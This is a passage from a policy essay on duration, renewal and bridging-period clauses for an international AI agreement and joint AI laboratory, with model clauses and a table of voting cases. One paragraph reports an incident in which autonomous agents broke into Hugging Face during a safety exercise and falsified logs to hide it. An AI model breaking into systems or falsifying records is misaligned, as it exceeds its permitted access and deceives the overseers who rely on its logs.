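> 3. The Depositary publishes each vote on receipt and certifies the result by 7 June. Any Member may dispute the result, or the lack of a certificate, by 14 June. The arbitrators named in Annex 1 give a final ruling by 28 June. If they give none, the certificate stands. If there is neither a ruling nor a certificate, the Members have not voted to end this Agreement.
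> 4. If this Agreement continues, this Article applies again every two years, with every date two years later each time.

This one ends the agreement unless the members renew it:

> (1) This Agreement ends at 24:00 UTC on 30 June 2029 unless a majority of all Members votes to renew it for two years. "All Members" means every Member on the Depositary's roll on 1 May 2029, whether or not it votes (so if there are twelve, the majority is seven). (2) A vote counts only if the Member signs it and the Depositary receives it between 1 and 31 May 2029. No meeting is necessary, and the dates in this Article stay the same if a meeting is suspended or never held. (3) The Depositary publishes each vote on receipt and certifies the result by 7 June. Any Member may dispute the result, or the lack of a certificate, by 14 June. The arbitrators named in Annex 1 give a final ruling by 28 June. If they give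 none, the certificate stands. If there is no certificate either, the Members have not renewed this Agreement. (4) If the Members renew this Agreement, this Article applies again at the end of each renewed term, with each date moved forward by two years. The Members may renew it any number of times.

The last clause gives the members six more months and then ends the agreement:

> (1) If a majority of all Members votes by 31 May 2029 to renew this Agreement, it continues until 24:00 UTC on 30 June 2031. If not, it continues until 24:00 UTC on 31 December 2029 (the bridging period) and then ends, unless a majority of all Members votes by 30 November 2029 to renew it until 30 June 2031. "All Members" means every Member on the Depositary's roll on 1 May 2029, whether or not it votes, so if there are twelve, the majority is seven. (2) A vote counts only if the Member signs it and the Depositary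 receives it in the month before the deadline. No meeting is necessary, and the dates in this Article stay the same if a meeting is suspended or does not take place. (3) The Depositary publishes each vote on receipt and certifies the result within 7 days of each deadline. Any Member may dispute the result, or the lack of a certificate, within 14 days of the deadline. The arbitrators named in Annex 1 give a final ruling within 28 days of the deadline. If they do not rule, the certificate stands. If there is neither a ruling nor a certificate, this Agreement is not renewed. (4) The Members may not extend the bridging period. At the end of a renewed term, this Article applies again, with each date two years later and no more than one bridging period.

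The fixed roll prevents arguments about how many votes make a majority. If two of the twelve members left in April, the roll on 1 May would have ten names and a majority would be six. If they left in mid-May, they would still count and a majority would still be seven.

Voting closes a month before the agreement can end, which leaves time to settle a dispute while everyone still accepts that the agreement is in force. The members have to name the arbitrators in advance, because choosing them in June 2029 could itself end in deadlock. The annex should also name substitutes, since an arbitrator may die or resign.

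A rule that every vote be published settles in advance whether the ballot is open. Members that feared pressure from a powerful ally could instead have the Depositary publish only the running total, but the arbitrators would then have to check the signed votes in private.

An agreement that can end also needs rules for shutting the laboratory down. Forethought's plan would spread data centres across the founding countries and split the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) among them. If the agreement ended without such rules, each founder would hold part of a valuable and possibly dangerous system, and it would be unclear who could run it. The duties to protect the weights, and not to run the model without the others' approval, should therefore outlast the agreement. ITER's members reserved five years for shutdown. An AI laboratory could probably shut down faster,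 but it would still need to start before the agreement ends.

### Testing the clauses on a divided laboratory

A clause modelled on Article X.2 might read: "In June 2029 a conference shall decide, by a majority of all Members, whether this Agreement shall continue indefinitely or be extended for a fixed period or periods." Suppose six of the twelve members want the laboratory to go on, four want to close it, and two are absent. The four opponents cannot vote for closure, so they vote for the shortest fixed period they can propose. As at the 1995 conference, at least seven members, a majority, must also be present for a decision.

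| Case | Continue unless ended | End unless renewed | Bridging period, then end | Modelled on Article X.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No meeting takes place, but ten members send in their votes | Four votes to end it, so it continues | Six votes to renew, one short, so it ends on 30 June | It runs until 31 December, then ends unless seven members renew it | No decision, and no rule for what follows |
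| Only the six supporters attend and vote | No votes to end it, so it continues | Six votes to renew, so it ends on 30 June | Same as above | No quorum, and no rule for what follows |
| Ten members vote and the result is 6 to 4 | Four votes to end it, so it continues | Six votes to renew, so it ends on 30 June | Same as above | No option has seven votes, and no rule for what follows |
| After a 6 to 4 vote, the members suspend the meeting until September | It continues | It ends on 30 June, before the meeting resumes | It runs until 31 December, and the September meeting can look for a seventh vote | It may stay in force during the suspension, but the clause does not settle this |
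| In May the chair declares a renewal adopted without a vote, only six members sign, and one member contests it in August | It continues, since it needed no renewal | It ends on 30 June, because the declaration does not count as seven votes | It runs until 31 December, then ends unless seven members renew it | It depends on whether seven members supported the renewal, and nobody has authority to settle that |

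The first three clauses would give the same results if the numbers were reversed. If six members wanted to close the laboratory and four wanted to keep it, neither side would have seven votes, and the default would still apply. A member's absence therefore always favors the default.

The contested declaration is the most awkward case. Members could leave the May meeting believing they had renewed the agreement, because the chair had announced it and nobody had denied it. Under the clause that ends the agreement unless it is renewed, they would be wrong. But the Depositary would have published only six votes, so the supporters could see the problem and look for a seventh before 31 May. In 1995, Dhanapala relied on a list of sponsors to find that a majority existed. A similar list would work here if at least seven members had signed it as their vote on renewal and sent it to the Depositary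 in time.

If seven members had signed, a complaint in August would fail under all the model clauses, because the deadline for disputes was 14 June. The complaining member could still say that its allies had signed under pressure, but it would have nobody to take the complaint to. Some governments would think this unfair. The alternative is to leave the laboratory's existence open to challenge for months or years.

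Members could also limit the effects of a result they disliked, so the default determines which group has to act and how much time it has. After a lapse, the six supporters could sign a new agreement among themselves, though they might lose the money, chips or staff of the other six. If the agreement continued, the four opponents could use any right of withdrawal it gave them.

### The case for continuing

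Figures that Finke collected indicate how fast AI was changing in 2026. American models were about seven months ahead of the closest Chinese ones. The fastest build of a frontier data centre had taken about four months, although the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale one was 12 months.

Given these figures, a sudden end to limits on training looks dangerous. If a limit ended at midnight on 30 June, a developer that already had enough chips could start a larger training run the next morning. A state that started building a data centre that day, and matched the fastest construction so far, could have it ready by the end of October. With a lead of only seven months, the leader could fear being overtaken and a rival could hope to catch up, so both would have reason to start immediately, even if both would have preferred to keep the limits.

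The danger would also start before the end date. Finke points out that developers who expected the limits to end could prepare for larger projects, and that companies could concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision. In 1968, Foster had a similar worry about deadlines in the NPT.

A recent incident suggests that even a short gap in limits could matter. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Because these were existing systems, the incident does not prove that a limit on future training would have prevented it. But it makes it harder to argue that governments could safely go a few months without limits while negotiating new ones.

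Continuing the agreement by default protects its limits only as well as the withdrawal clause does. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest data-centre construction times, so that the parties would have time to respond if a state outside the agreement started to catch up. A member could then leave an agreement of unlimited duration in less time than the six-month bridging period in the model clause. MIRI's 12-month notice period would give the remaining members more time to react.

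### The case for lapsing

The main argument for letting an agreement lapse is that its limits may no longer make sense. Finke expects AI to keep improving under a fixed limit on computing power, because developers can use better training data and more efficient algorithms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the conference version of MIRI's draft. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make it less effective.

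A limit could also become too strict. If researchers found reliable ways to make powerful AI safe, an agreement with no end date could keep blocking useful systems after the reason for the limit had gone. Finke makes this objection to agreements that have no condition for relaxing them. Members that accepted a limit in 2027 could fairly say they never agreed to apply it to the very different technology of 2031.

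A fixed term, after which the agreement ends unless renewed, forces governments to reconsider the limits. Finke rates it highly for ease of verification, because anyone can tell when the date has arrived, but poorly for accuracy, because the date is unrelated to whether AI has become safer.

But lapse is a much better remedy for a limit that has become too strict than for one that has become too weak. If a limit on training no longer stops dangerous systems, the members need a lower limit, and removing the existing one would leave them with even less protection. The prospect of losing the agreement might push them to adopt a lower limit, but if the negotiation failed they would have no limit at all.

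A better way to deal with outdated limits is to make them easier to change than the agreement itself. Forethought's draft would require approval for training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> computing operations, but the joint organisation could change that figure as AI develops. Amending the Council of Europe's convention, by contrast, requires every party's acceptance. Unlimited duration combined with limits that nobody can change is probably the worst design for an agreement on a fast-moving technology.

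### Choosing a default

Continuation seems the better default for an agreement that limits dangerous AI, provided a majority can adjust the technical limits and members can leave after reasonable notice. An accidental lapse could quickly cause harm that is hard to reverse. If the agreement continues for too long, a majority can still end it at the next opportunity.

An agreement to run a joint laboratory, by contrast, can reasonably end unless its members renew it, if the shutdown rules keep the model weights secure. ITER's members chose this default. Members have to supply money, staff and computing power for as long as the laboratory runs, and it is hard to justify making them contribute to a project that most of them no longer support. Forethought's laboratory would also limit its members, who would agree not to train frontier models elsewhere. Its drafters could let the funding lapse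 while the limits continued.

A bridging period is a sensible compromise when a majority is within reach. The United States and China used something like it for their trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 November 2026. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that they extended it by two months for more time to negotiate, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* gives the new end date as 10 January 2027. But they had to agree on that extension, and might have had no extra time if they had fallen out first. The model clause gives members six months even if they can't agree on anything.

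Six months may be too long if the members mainly fear a race. A state that started building in July could have a new data centre ready before the agreement ended in December. A three-month bridging period would make this harder, at least at the speeds Finke reports, but would leave less time to find the missing vote. The members would also have to shorten the month reserved for certifying the result and settling disputes.

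The choice is much easier for the American and Chinese incident channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, told VOA that such a channel could remain useful during periods of heightened tension. The two governments are also most likely to cancel a meeting during those periods. The channel should therefore stay open by default, and one sentence would be enough: "This channel stays open until 90 days after either government gives written notice to close it, whether or not the Dialogue meets." The governments would still have to agree on which incidents to report. Triolo thought they would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them.

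None of these choices affects how clear an agreement is. The clause that continues the laboratory agreement by default and the clause that ends it use the same roll, majority, voting month, certificate and arbitrators. They differ only in the sentences that set the default and its consequences, and both give a definite result in all five cases in the table. Governments that disagree about the default can agree on the rest of the clause first, but they would do better to settle the default when they sign, before anyone knows which side will be short of votes.
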